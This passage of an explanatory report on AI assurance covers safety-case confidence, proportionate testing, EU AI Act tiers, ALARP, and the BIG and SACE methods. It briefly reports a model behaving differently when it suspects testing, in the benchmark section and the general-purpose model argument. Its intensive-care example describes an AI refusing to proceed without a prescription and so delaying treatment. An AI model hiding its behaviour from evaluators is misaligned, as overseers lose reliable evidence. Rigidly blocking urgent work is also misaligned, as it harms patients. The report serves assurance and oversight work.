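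By these formulas, trust of about 98.5% would produce the fall to 98.76%. The effect on the interval is much larger. Uncertainty would rise from 0.00005 to about 0.015, the same as after about 130 completely trustworthy tests, and the interval would start at about 96%. Running another million tests of the same kind would hardly help, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from distrust of the tests. The developers would gain more by checking the labels or collecting data where the system will operate.

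Herd and Burton tried the method on a model that recognises road signs. They considered a car that drives itself on motorways but must hand control back to the driver at roadworks, where missing a sign could be dangerous. The model recognised 470 of the 480 roadworks signs in the test data, a recall of 98%. The lower end of the interval was 95.6% when they accounted only for the small number of signs, and 94% when they also allowed for errors in the model's stated confidence. Herd and Burton conclude that a safety argument should assume a recall of no more than 94%. They then supposed that the test data had left out some of the combinations of weather, light and road condition in which the car would drive. The lower end fell to 91% with 1% of the combinations missing, and to 70% with 10% missing.

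The exact percentages are somewhat doubtful because they depend on conventions, such as the 2 in the formulas and the treatment of complete ignorance as a 50% chance of success. Herd and Burton say that researchers still need to check how well the results match the real statistical uncertainty. The method is more convincing as a way to find which doubt matters most. In the road-sign example, gaps in the test data could do far more damage than either of the other two problems.

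### Benchmark scores

A good test result for a general-purpose AI model can also mean different things. Suppose a model answers 98% of test questions correctly on a single try. If it always fails on the same 2%, it will get the other 98% right however often the testers ask. If it instead has a 2% chance of failing on any question each time, it will get only about 82% of the questions right ten times in a row.

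The score from a single try is the same in both cases. A hospital that uses a language model to summarise patients' notes every day needs a patient's drug allergy to appear in every summary. A score from single tries is the wrong evidence for that purpose, however many questions it covers.

A pass is also weaker evidence when a model suspects that it is being tested, because the model might pass and still behave badly in real use. The UK AI Security Institute reported this kind of suspicion in a leading model in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

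### Combining confidence across a case

A director who has judged each piece of evidence still has to judge the whole case. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) compares this to judging a weather forecast. If such forecasts have been wrong one time in 20, the claim "It will be sunny tomorrow" deserves 95% confidence. Developers can often justify more confidence by making a weaker claim. "This model poses no cyber risk" is a strong claim that is hard to support, whereas a limit on the probability of losses above a stated sum is weaker and easier to defend.

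Barrett and colleagues applied Assurance 2.0 to part of a safety case arguing that an AI model cannot give cyber attackers dangerous help. This part had seven components, all of which had to hold. To be 95% confident in the overall claim, they needed 99.3% confidence in each component, since 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95. Adding the doubts gives nearly the same answer, since seven doubts of 0.7% total 4.9%. Barrett and colleagues expect 99.3% confidence to be very hard to reach, particularly where a component depends on judgements about the future, and a complete case would have many more than seven components.

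Bloomfield and Rushby had recommended both of these calculations. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, no longer do so for general use, because the results are always very low at the top of a large case and hardly depend on how the argument works. Their new method chooses a calculation according to how the subclaims support the claim above them:

| How the subclaims work | Calculation | Example |
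|---|---|---|
| Each gives separate grounds for the same claim | Multiply the doubts | Confidence of 95% from testing and 90% from automated code analysis gives 99.5% |
| Each covers a different part of the risk | Average the confidences, weighted by share of the risk | 90%, 95% and 80%, for 60%, 30% and 10% of the risk, gives 90.5% |
| All must succeed for the claim to hold | Multiply the confidences | Seven components at 99.3% give 95% |

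The assessor then multiplies the result by the confidence in the side claim, such as the claim that two kinds of evidence are independent or that a list of hazards is complete.

This fits the way people reason better than a single rule for every argument, but two of the results need care. In the first row, if the assessor is only 90% confident that testing and code analysis are independent enough, the overall figure drops to about 89.5%, below the 95% from testing alone. The rule is too harsh here, because good results from code analysis should not make anyone less confident. The rule in the second row may be too generous. If the claim is that all three hazards are under control, the probability that it is true cannot exceed 80%, the confidence in the weakest part. The 90.5% describes how much of the risk the case has dealt with. A director should know which of these two things a figure describes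 before quoting it to a regulator.

Confidence matters to the decision because of what happens if the case is wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby give a formula for this:

overall risk = (confidence × risk if the case is right) + (doubt × risk if the case is wrong)

Suppose the stated risk of serious harm in the hospital's case is 1 in 10,000 patients, but the risk would be 1 in 100 if the case were wrong. (These figures are invented too.) At 95% confidence in the case, the overall risk is about 6 in 10,000, six times the stated risk, and most of it comes from the 5% chance that the case is wrong. Raising confidence to 99% would cut the overall risk to about 2 in 10,000. Halving the stated risk, with confidence still at 95%, would barely change the overall risk.

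### Whether the numbers mislead

Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined 12 ways of calculating confidence in an assurance case. They took the inventors' own examples and changed the inputs to see whether the results still made sense. For nine of the 12 methods they found a case where the results did not. The other three had no worked example that was suitable for the exercise. (Bloomfield and Rushby's 2020 paper says that all 12 failed, which overstates the result.)

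One example concerned a system with 21 hazards. When Graydon and Holloway replaced good evidence about one hazard with evidence that was almost worthless, the whole system's safety score fell only from 0.80 to 0.77. The good evidence about the other hazards had hidden the problem. They then described 19 of the well-controlled hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or the evidence, and the score dropped to 0.08.

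Another method produced 86% confidence that a system was safe even when the assessor had almost no confidence that the list of hazards was complete. A third scored a hazard log partly on whether different people had written and checked it and whether there was information about their competence. Graydon and Holloway imagined a log written and checked by two completely incompetent engineers who worked separately and whose failings were well documented. That log could earn a very high score, because the records of their failings would count as information about their competence.

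They found little evidence in the methods' favour. One method's inventors had compared it with the judgements of 31 master's students. Its results differed from a student's judgement about as much as a student's two judgements of the same argument differed from each other. That is encouraging, but the inventors had tuned the method on the same data. For another method, 13 of 21 safety experts surveyed agreed that it would make assessments more accurate, but the survey did not test whether it did.

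Graydon and Holloway accept that the counterexamples may be rare exceptions and that the methods may usually work, but say that it would take experiments or historical studies to show this. They also reject the argument that assessors have to use something. A number of unknown quality may be worse than a verbal judgement of unknown quality, because readers tend to trust the number more.

Bloomfield and Rushby's main answer, in Assurance 2.0, is that assessors first deal with the defeaters and decide whether each claim is true, and only then calculate confidence. Assessors working in this order would have rejected the case with 21 hazards as soon as they saw the worthless evidence, before any average could hide it. The Assurance 2.0 calculation also gives sensible results when the hazard list is doubtful. If the rest of the argument deserves 90% confidence, total confidence is 89.9% when the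 assessor is almost sure the list is complete, 76.5% when the assessor is 85% sure, and close to zero when the assessor has almost no confidence in it.

Bloomfield and Rushby are less convincing about how a case divides its claims. If one claim has 95% confidence and another has 50%, the average is 72.5%. If the developer splits the first into ten smaller claims, each still at 95%, the average rises to 90.9%. They call this example contrived, because each smaller claim would have less evidence and so deserve less confidence. An honest assessor might well lower those scores, but the formula does not require it, and a developer who wants approval has a reason to leave them at 95%.

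They also argue that words can mislead as badly as numbers. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, people understood "fair chance" differently, which contributed to the invasion's failure. But they also acknowledge the danger of relying on numbers. Before the Challenger disaster, engineers had serious concerns about how the shuttle's seals would perform in the cold, while managers relied on numerical estimates that ignored the possibility of catastrophic failure.

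The reply answers most of the counterexamples with reasoning and worked examples. It doesn't provide what Graydon and Holloway had asked for, starting with a demonstration that different people get similar results when they apply a method to the same argument. Until somebody demonstrates this for the new method, a director would be unwise to defend a decision by saying that the case scored 95%.

The figures have a more modest use inside the assessment. Barrett and colleagues found it hard to put credible numbers on confidence, but trying to do so could improve the safety case by showing them which doubts mattered most. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes software for checking Assurance 2.0 cases and likewise holds that no single measurement can capture confidence. It looks separately at the positive argument, the search for defeaters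 and the doubts that remain. If questioned, the hospital's director could cover the same three points by explaining why a bad tool would probably have failed the test on late readings, who tried to prove the case wrong, and which doubts the hospital knowingly accepted.

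## Matching the effort of assurance to the risk

In its list, Synoptix calls for assurance to be proportionate. This means deciding at the start how demanding the assurance should be, and later when to stop. The hospital director who knowingly accepts some remaining doubts about an AI tool has decided to stop, and may have to explain why one more test was not worth running.

### Integrity levels

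Safety engineers decide how strict the requirements for each safety function should be by giving it an integrity level, which rises with the risk the function has to control. According to *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a railway function at level 4, the highest, must have fewer than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours, or about 11,400 years. The limit is ten times looser at level 3 and a hundred times looser at level 2. On the Copenhagen Metro, the functions that prevent conflicting train movements and control speed are at level 4, while the function that manages the doors is at level 3.

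Engineers can measure how often hardware breaks at random, but software does not wear out. According to *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026), they instead use more rigorous techniques to build software as the level rises. The target is a failure rate, but much of the evidence is about how carefully people worked, which makes a low failure rate more likely but cannot be used to calculate it.

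The level of assurance a system needs depends on what else could prevent a failure from causing an accident. Hawkins and colleagues describe the main flight computer of the Boeing 777, whose failure could leave the crew with no other means of control. It needed the highest level of assurance, including triple redundancy and mathematical proofs. At the Sizewell B nuclear power station, a separate hard-wired system backs up the computerised one that protects the reactor. Because the two are independent, the software can have a lower level of assurance than the protection system as a whole. The hospital's tool is more like Sizewell B, since ward nurses still make their usual checks. If they started to rely on the tool and checked less often, it would need stronger assurance even though its code had not changed.

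Industries also use different criteria to set the level. Under the cross-industry standard IEC 61508, it depends on how much the function has to reduce the risk. Aircraft software standards put more weight on severity. Rapita Systems, a company that sells software testing tools, says the aircraft scale runs from level A, for catastrophic outcomes, to level E, for no effect on safety. Under the car standard ISO 26262, the level also depends on whether the driver could still control the vehicle.

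Integrity levels are less helpful for AI. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) reports that IEC 61508 recommends against AI at level 2 or above, because AI may make software harder to understand, predict and verify. Railways do not currently use AI to detect obstacles on the track, for similar reasons. A developer can use the levels to work out how much confidence a dangerous function needs, but the standard offers no recognised way to establish that confidence in an AI component.

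### Legal tiers

The EU's AI Act scales effort by sorting uses of AI into four tiers, which the European Commission describes as follows:

| Tier | Examples | Requirement | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Social scoring; emotion recognition at work | Ban | February 2025 for most banned practices; December 2026 for "nudification" apps |
| High risk: listed uses | Sorting CVs; credit scoring; examining visa applications | Full set of duties | 2 December 2027 |
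| High risk: AI in regulated products | Safety components of lifts or toys | Full set of duties | 2 August 2028 |
| Transparency risk | Chatbots; deepfakes | Tell people that they are dealing with AI or its output | August 2026 |
| Minimal or no risk | Spam filters; video games | None | – |

Before putting a high-risk system on the market, its provider must assess and reduce the risks, use high-quality data, and make the system log its activity. The provider must also write detailed documentation, give clear information to the organisations that will use the system, arrange human oversight, and achieve a high level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

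The duties for listed uses were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them because technical standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready. A system already on the market when the duties start generally does not have to meet them until its design changes significantly. A company that launches a CV-sorting tool in November 2027 may therefore have much less to do than one that launches an identical tool two months later, although the risk to job applicants is the same.

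Tiers are easy to apply, and companies can predict what they will have to do. But tiers are coarse. A tool that sorts CVs for a small firm falls in the same tier as one that examines visa applications for a whole country. The Act leaves finer adjustments to each provider's risk management. Teichmann notes in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* that the Act sets no numerical limits for harms such as bias or loss of privacy. Providers in the same tier could therefore accept very different levels of bias.

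### Scores and risk appetite

Scoring can distinguish between systems in the same tier. The usual tool is a risk matrix, a grid that plots the severity of a harm against its likelihood. *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (2024) describes one from international civil aviation with five levels of severity and five of likelihood. In this matrix, more severe harms have lower acceptable likelihoods.

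Some organisations multiply the two scores instead, which can mislead. On scales of one to five, a very rare death (severity 5, likelihood 1) and a constant minor nuisance (severity 1, likelihood 5) both score 5. The severity scores only rank harms and don't measure how much worse a death is than a nuisance. A matrix with a separate limit for each severity avoids this mistake.

Assessors should also consider exposure, meaning how many people face the risk and how often. Suppose the housing tool ranks 3% of urgent applications as non-urgent. It would fail six families a year in an agency that receives 200 urgent applications annually, and 1,200 in a national service that receives 40,000. The national service therefore has much more reason to pay for another test.

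In an article for techUK, Synoptix describes proportionate assurance as matching both the risk a system poses and stakeholders' risk appetite (how much risk they are willing to accept). These can lead to different priorities. Applicants might tolerate a fairly common delay but not even a small chance that the tool disadvantages them because of their ethnicity. A score based only on severity and likelihood could still rank the delay first.

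*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written for the US Department of Defense, takes tailoring further. Developers adapt the assurance work to the system's purpose, setting and possible effects, and establish how stakeholders will express their confidence. The framework does not set an acceptable level of risk. Instead, developers keep assessing and improving the system until the designated people accept its assurance case. This gives developers a clear stopping point but does not help them decide whether the case should have been accepted.

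### As low as reasonably practicable

Without a rule for when to stop, organisations can fall into what Synoptix calls "paralysis by analysis". Telling them to reduce risk as far as possible makes this worse, since they can nearly always do more.

*Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) describes what happened when the European Commission insisted on such a rule for medical devices. In 2010 the Commission objected to a standard that let manufacturers weigh costs, and a later version ruled out economic considerations. The organisations that certify devices then complained that it was unclear "where to stop reducing risk". The rule also encouraged companies to hide how they made decisions, with one consultancy advising manufacturers to put their economic analysis in a separate document.

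The Commission's draft of the AI Act also used the phrase "as far as possible". The final text, in the European Commission's *Article 9*, requires providers to reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible", and requires the remaining risk to be "judged to be acceptable". Teichmann interprets this as a duty to keep reducing risk until doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefits. That rule would be workable, but this part of the Act mentions neither cost nor disproportion, so a provider cannot be sure that a court would accept it.

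The idea of gross disproportion comes from British safety law, which requires employers to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. In a 1949 case about whether a coal mine should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road, the Court of Appeal held that the owner could refuse a precaution only if the money, time and trouble it required were grossly disproportionate to the risk. *ALARP "at a glance"*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to save five employees from bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is not.

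Ordinary cost-benefit analysis rejects a precaution if it costs more than it saves. ALARP is stricter, since it rejects a precaution only if the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit, and the disproportion required grows with the risk. HSE has no formula for gross disproportion, but its guidance on cost-benefit analysis gives rules of thumb that its nuclear inspectors use. Under these, a precaution can be required even if it costs up to three times its benefits for risks to workers, twice its benefits for low risks to the public, and ten times for high risks to the public.

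Most employers never need this calculation, because following established good practice is usually enough. It matters more for new technology, where good practice may not exist yet, though HSE does not accept a cost-benefit analysis as the only argument. HSE also disregards whether a particular company can afford a precaution. The EU's 2026 amendments are more lenient, letting all small and medium-sized providers of high-risk AI use a simplified quality management system. This helps small companies compete, but their tools can do as much harm as those of large companies.

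Many industries combine a fixed upper limit on risk with a requirement to keep risks as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) explains that risks above the limit are unacceptable, and those in a band below it must be ALARP. Below the band, nobody has to show that further reduction would cost too much.

### Whether to run one more test

A test does not make anyone safer unless somebody acts on the result. Its benefit is therefore the harm that people would avoid by finding a fault and fixing it:

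expected harm averted = chance of a fault × chance that the test finds it × harm the fault would cause

Suppose the hospital has solved its problem with late readings and is considering another trial, which would cost £100,000. (These figures are invented.) Its engineers think there is a 4% chance that the tool has another serious fault. If it does, the trial has a 75% chance of finding it. By the time routine monitoring revealed the fault, it would have caused harm that the hospital values at £4 million. The expected harm averted by the trial is 0.04 × 0.75 × £4 million = £120,000. This is more than the trial would cost, so it is worth running if the hospital would fix any fault it found and the repair would cost little.

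If the trial finds nothing, the chance of a serious fault falls from 4% to about 1%, so a second trial of the same quality is worth less. The table shows how the decision changes as each trial comes back clean:

| Trial | Chance of a fault beforehand | Expected harm averted | If benefits must exceed costs | If costs may reach ten times the benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4% | £120,000 | Run it | Run it |
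| Second | 1.03% | £31,000 | Stop | Run it |
| Third | 0.26% | £7,800 | Stop | Stop |

A hospital that applied the strictest of the nuclear inspectors' rules of thumb would run two trials instead of one. Even under this rule, the hospital would eventually stop testing, because each clean result makes the next trial less valuable. The calculation assumes that the second trial could find faults the first one missed. A repeat of the first trial on the same wards would probably miss the same faults, so the hospital would do better to spend the money on a different kind of test.

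The 4% estimate is the weakest number. The first trial is worth its cost only if the chance of a fault is above 3.3%. At 2% it would avert only £60,000 of expected harm, and at 8% it would avert £240,000. An engineer who wanted to launch could pick 2% and seem just as reasonable. HSE therefore expects people to vary their assumptions and see whether the answer changes, especially when they use the analysis to argue against doing more.

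Uncertainty can also be a reason to test. Suppose the engineers think the chance of a fault is most likely 1%, which would make the trial worth only £30,000. But the supplier may have changed how the software reads blood results, in which case the chance would be 20%. If they put the probability of that change at one in five, the average chance of a fault is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 20% = 4.8%, and the trial would avert £144,000 of expected harm. The hospital would have stopped testing too soon if it had used only the most likely figure.

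The hospital might do better still to find out first whether the supplier has changed the software. Running the trial straight away has an expected net benefit of £44,000. If an engineer could check for £10,000, the hospital could run the trial only if the software had changed. There is a one in five chance that it has, and the trial would then be worth £500,000 more than it cost. The expected net benefit of checking first is therefore £100,000 minus the £10,000 fee, or £90,000. Under the rule that allows costs of ten times the benefits, however, the hospital would run the trial whatever the engineer found.

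### Lenient classification

Providers apply the AI Act's high-risk test to their own systems, so a company can save money by interpreting the test in its own favour. Under the 2026 amendments, a component has a safety function only if its intended purpose, as determined by the provider, is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. A provider might therefore say that a component's purpose is to improve efficiency. This would not always work, because the definition of a safety component also includes anything whose failure endangers people or property.

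A provider can also argue that a system with a listed use poses no significant risk. The provider must document its reasons before launch and register the system in an EU database, and national authorities can ask to see the assessment. These duties leave evidence of a bad classification, but someone has to check that evidence to catch the mistake.

Clearer rules should help too. In May 2026 the Commission published the *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, which include practical examples. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of the year. The examples make a lenient classification harder to defend, but they will not cover every new product.

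### Rare catastrophes

Expected harm is a poor guide when the harm would be enormous and its probability is almost unknown. Suppose a £10 million test has a 50% chance of finding a fault that could cause £1 trillion of harm. If the probability of that harm is one in a million, the test averts £500,000 of expected harm, far less than it costs. If the probability is one in 10,000, it averts £50 million, five times its cost. Nobody has a record of such catastrophes that would show which probability is closer to the truth. HSE notes that uncertainty is generally greatest for unlikely events with severe consequences. It also gives extra weight to accidents that kill many people at once, because society is more averse to one accident that kills ten people than to ten that kill one each.

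One approach is to base the level of assurance on the severity of the possible harm, as aviation largely does, so that nobody can avoid the work by claiming that a disaster is improbable. *How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* similarly recommends tolerating only a very low risk of the most catastrophic outcomes. But such a limit doesn't help much if nobody can tell whether a system meets it.

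Developers of the most advanced models mostly use capability thresholds, which require stronger safeguards once a model can do something dangerous. Testers can measure a model's capabilities more easily than they can estimate the probability of a disaster. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) compares these thresholds to integrity levels and suggests that industry standards for the particular hazards they cover would be useful. Developers currently set the thresholds themselves under voluntary commitments. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* proposes using risk limits to help decide where to set capability thresholds, which would at least make developers explain their choices.

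### Models without a single use

A general-purpose model has no single use that could determine its risk tier. The AI Act therefore has separate rules for such models, which have applied since August 2025. They cover matters such as transparency and copyright, and also require providers to assess and reduce systemic risks, which may arise when a model is very capable or widely used. An organisation that builds a high-risk system on a model must still meet the duties for that system. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the draft guidelines extend this approach to AI agents whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose, so a developer could not avoid the duties by dividing the work among several agents.

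Classifying each use separately can still underestimate the total risk. If 5,000 organisations use the same model for minor tasks, each may reasonably decide on light checks, yet one fault in the model could affect all of them at once. Only the model's developer can fix such a fault, and it may be the only party that knows how widely the model is used. It therefore makes sense for the developer to match its assurance effort to the model's total use, even if each customer's use is low-risk.

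### Whose appetite counts

The housing agency's managers decide how much risk to accept, but the families who apply bear most of it. Synoptix refers to the risk appetite of "stakeholders" without saying whose should prevail if they disagree. Managers under pressure to cut costs may be willing to accept more missed urgent cases than a family about to lose its home would be.

When a factory protects its workers by pumping fumes outside, HSE subtracts the added risk to neighbours from the benefit to workers. If the tool saved caseworkers time but made some families wait longer, the housing agency could likewise subtract the harm of the longer waits from the benefit of the time saved. The agency would then have to take the families into account, but it would still decide how much their wait mattered.

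Fraser and Bello y Villarino argue that decisions about acceptable risk depend on values, and so need guidance from regulators and meaningful input from the people affected. Applicants who cannot judge an error rate can still say whether they would rather the tool missed an urgent case or delayed several less urgent ones, and the agency could use their answer to decide where to test hardest. Because the agency could still overrule them, applicants also need a limit on risk that the agency has no power to raise.

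## Covering the whole system and keeping up with change

An organisation can match its assurance effort to the risk but still spend it all on the model. Habli and colleagues describe a satellite with an on-board AI model that detects wildfires and alerts the ground. One requirement is that emergency services hear of a fire within three hours of its start. If the satellite passed over a forest only once every 12 hours, alerts would come too late for about three fires in four, even if the model never made a mistake.

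A system with a good model can also fail because of how people work. In intensive care, nurses are normally supposed to wait for a written prescription before giving a drug, but in an emergency a doctor may tell the nurse to go ahead, then write the prescription later. An AI system that refused to proceed without an electronic prescription would follow the official procedure but delay urgent treatment.

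Other parts of a system can make up for a weak model. If an AI component steadies a drone, a simple monitor can block any unexpectedly large command to the propellers. This works because the monitor can detect a dangerous command from its size, without computing the correct one. A model that labels images is much harder to monitor, because in normal use there is no correct label to compare with its answer.

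### A security breach that introduces bias

In its article for techUK, Synoptix gives the example of a security breach that introduces bias. It doesn't explain how, but this could plausibly happen with the housing tool. Suppose an intruder gets into the agency's records and changes 150 of one district's 500 urgent applications to "non-urgent" (these figures are invented), and the agency then retrains the tool on these records.

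The security team finds that nobody copied any personal data, closes the gap and reports the incident as resolved. The fairness team later uses the same records to compare districts. In the affected district, the tool flags 343 of the 350 applications still marked as urgent, or 98%, the same rate as elsewhere. But if the tool has learned to rank the other 150 as non-urgent, it flags only 343 of the 500 families in urgent need, or 69%.

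Both teams did their usual work competently, but the security team did not ask who would use the altered records, and the fairness team did not check for tampering. An assurance case could connect their work by including a claim that the records used in the fairness test are genuine. The security team would have to support that claim, and any breach of the records would mean reviewing it again.

### The BIG argument

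In 2025, Habli and colleagues published the BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument, which they designed to bring such concerns together in one safety case.

A balanced argument covers safety alongside other values, such as privacy and fairness, and makes the trade-offs explicit. For example, a robot that helps people with limited movement get dressed at home has to monitor them to do so safely, but they may be undressed at the time. More monitoring might prevent some injuries but intrude unacceptably on privacy, so the developers should agree on the level of monitoring with the people affected or their representatives.

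An integrated argument connects the technical work to its ethical, social and engineering context, so that a finding in one area can change the work in another. For instance, researchers trained a model to recommend treatment for sepsis, including doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Sudden changes in dose can seriously harm patients. Across 2,160 cases, the model recommended a change of more than 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute in 35%, compared with 3% for clinicians. The researchers therefore added a penalty to the model's training objective:

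penalty = λ × max(|change in dose| − 0.75, 0)

The penalty is zero for changes up to 0.75 and grows with the size of any larger change, while λ sets its weight. The researchers also gave the model the relative change in dose as an input. After retraining, it recommended large changes in 8% of cases, still nearly three times the clinicians' rate. A clinical hazard had directly shaped the training, but these figures don't show whether patients would do better.

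A grounded argument links measures such as accuracy to established safety practice, which starts from hazards. For the wildfire service, the hazards are that emergency services miss a fire or go to one that doesn't exist. The service must therefore identify 95% of the active fires that the satellite's instrument captures and locate them to within 200 metres. It must also raise no more false alarms than the current alert service, which averages 52 a month.

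The BIG argument arranges a safety case in modules. The top module is an ethics argument based on the PRAISE pattern. One or more system arguments support it, covering the equipment, software and people around the AI. Arguments about individual models support the system arguments, using AMLAS for models with a specific purpose. Some problems affect several modules. For example, if staff are afraid to disagree with an AI tool, this weakens both the ethical claim that the tool respects human autonomy and the system-level claim that human oversight controls the risk.

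The paper takes each of its examples from a different system, so it doesn't show a complete case for any one system, from ethical principles down to training data. Habli and colleagues say case studies are urgently needed.

### A general-purpose model inside an application

Suppose the hospital's tool for summarising patients' notes also looks up relevant passages in the treatment guidelines and gives them to its language model. Under the BIG argument, the safety case would divide the work as follows:

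- **General-purpose model argument:** this covers capabilities that would cause concern in any setting, such as hiding behaviour during tests. For each one, the case argues either that the model cannot cause an unacceptable outcome or that controls reduce the risk. The evidence includes evaluations, independent audits and attempts to break the model's safeguards.
- **Purpose-specific model argument:** this covers how the hospital adapted the model, including the guideline look-up, and how well it summarises the hospital's own notes.
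- **System argument:** this covers what doctors do with the summaries and what happens if one omits an allergy.

An optional link connects the two model arguments. This structure makes it harder for the hospital to present the developer's tests for dangerous capabilities as evidence that summaries are complete. But the hospital depends on the developer for much of the general-purpose argument and can rarely check it. Habli and colleagues noted in 2025 that research on such arguments was at an early stage and had not yet been independently scrutinized.

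*Clear, Compelling Arguments*, which Habli co-wrote, criticizes safety cases for the most advanced models for concentrating on the decision to release them. In aerospace, engineers make a system safe through decisions throughout its development, and tests such as simulated bird strikes are only part of the argument that it is safe. AI developers could similarly explain how they changed a model's training to limit its knowledge of weapons.

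This is reasonable, but the comparison has limits. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that developers discover a model's capabilities after training instead of specifying them beforehand. Evidence of careful development therefore can't replace tests of the finished model. Habli and colleagues themselves say that designing frontier models for safety is perhaps one of the hardest objectives, and suggest concentrating on how people use the models.

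### SACE and the operating context

The BIG argument's system module uses SACE, a method for autonomous systems, which can make decisions without direct human control. A robot that delivers small packages around an office is one such system. In *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), developers begin with the setting in which the system will operate.

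The developers first define what the robot does by itself. In this example, a person loads the packages. They then write an operational domain model, which describes the conditions in which the robot should be safe. If the robot uses lidar, a laser-based sensor that may not detect see-through materials, the model must include what walls and doors are made of. But too much detail makes the analysis unmanageable, since just ten features with four possible values each would give more than a million combinations.

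Next, the developers describe scenarios, such as the robot and a person approaching a corner from opposite directions. They cannot list every scenario in a complex setting, so they ask experienced people to review the list and compare it with records from systems already in use. The table shows how the eight stages might continue for the office robot. Apart from the shared corridors, the details are invented.

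| Stage | What the developers do | Office robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operating context | Define the tasks, conditions and scenarios | It delivers packages along corridors that staff also use |
| 2. Hazardous scenarios | Combine a scenario, the state of the surroundings and a decision by the system | Someone carrying hot coffee nears a blind corner, and the robot keeps its speed |
| 3. Safe operating concept | Specify how the system must operate to control the hazards | It slows down before blind corners |
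| 4. Safety requirements | Turn the concept into requirements for each level of the design | At its corner speed, it can stop within half a metre |
| 5. Design | Justify the design as a way to meet the requirements | A second type of sensor detects glass |
| 6. Hazardous failures | Look for dangers that the design introduces | The sensors disagree, and the robot stops in front of a fire exit |
| 7. Operation outside the context | Plan how the system will recognise and handle conditions beyond its limits | The lights fail, so it moves to the wall and stops |
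| 8. Verification | Collect evidence that the system meets its requirements | It passes tests at real corners, with glass walls and in the dark |

Developers can find at any stage that they need to return to an earlier one. For instance, the blocked fire exit is a new hazard, so they would go back to stage 2 and then revise the requirements.

SACE's top-level claim is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life, but SACE covers only work before deployment. A team could complete all eight stages and still have no plan for finding out that the office had installed a new kind of glass door. Hawkins and colleagues also take the definition of "sufficiently safe" as given, and do not explicitly cover the added risks of several autonomous systems working together.

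### What a change does to an existing case

AI applications often depend on models that another company maintains, and Lee and colleagues note that these can change without notice. The application's owner may then have a sound safety case for a version that is no longer in use.

The safety case for the hospital's early-warning tool claims that the tool flags patients in time, that a team reviews those patients promptly, and that ward nurses keep checking the patients it doesn't flag. Which of these claims need to be reassessed depends on what changes.

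| What changes | Example | Claims to reopen |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The supplier replaces version 4 with version 5 | The top-level claim, which names version 4, and all three subclaims |
| Data | The laboratory reports a blood test in different units | Timely flagging, because the tool receives different information from what it received in the test |
| Users | Temporary staff replace experienced nurses | Prompt reviews and checks on unflagged patients |
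| Setting | The hospital starts using the tool on children's wards | The top-level claim, all three subclaims and the completeness of the hazard log |

Reopening a claim means checking whether its evidence and reasoning still apply, which may not require a new test. For instance, if software converts the new laboratory units before they reach the tool, the hospital may only need to check the conversion.

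A new model can affect claims that seem unrelated to it. Suppose the hospital has fixed its late readings, so that version 4 flags 92% of the patients who become seriously ill, and the team reviews 97% of flagged patients within an hour. About 89% of seriously ill patients then get a prompt review. Version 5 flags 95% of these patients, but it also raises the total number of flags from 25 to 45 a day, and the team can review only 30 promptly. If the team cannot tell which flags matter most, only about 63% of seriously ill patients get a prompt review, even though the new model detects more of them.

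An AI agent can also change while its model stays the same. For example, an agent that gains permission to send emails can do new kinds of harm. *Accountable partial understanding* recommends that assurance arguments for agents track the authority people have delegated to the agent, the assumptions that have changed, the events that would invalidate a claim, and any evidence produced by AI. If an AI tool selected or summarised the test results, a fault in that tool could mean that claims about the agent need to be reassessed.

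### Monitoring after launch

Someone has to notice a change before anyone can reopen a claim. Burton and colleagues propose monitoring at technical, operational and regulatory levels. At the hospital, technical monitoring could track missing readings and the number of flags, and operational monitoring could track whether nurses still check unflagged patients. If nurses gradually checked those patients less, the technical figures might still look normal.

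A regulator could combine reports from many hospitals to find rarer problems. A fault that harms one patient in 50,000 would appear about once every five years in a hospital that uses the tool on 10,000 patients a year. Across 100 such hospitals, it would appear about 20 times a year.

### Two proposals for continuous assurance

People can't keep a safety case up to date by hand if developers release new versions every day. Two proposals from 2026 would automate part of the work. *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* (Lupo, Vo and Locke, 2026) borrows from cyber security, where organisations continuously check that their controls work instead of relying on periodic audits. It is aimed at AI agents, some of which exist for only seconds. Zhao's *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, published in the 2026 proceedings of the AAAI artificial intelligence conference, builds assurance into the automated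 process that developers use to build, test and release AI systems.

| | Lupo and colleagues | Zhao |
|---|---|---|
| What software would do | Collect results from existing tools, combine them into scores and compare the scores with thresholds | Record safety assertions about each component, update them after changes, and block or reverse a release that breaks a rule |
| Evidence reported | Success rates, passes and failures, and a red, amber or green status with any exceptions | A measured value, the metric, the conditions, a link to the test log and a fingerprint of the file tested |
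| What people still decide | Claims, risks, tests, weights, thresholds and what to do about the result | Metrics, rules for combining them, release thresholds and questions that have no good metric |
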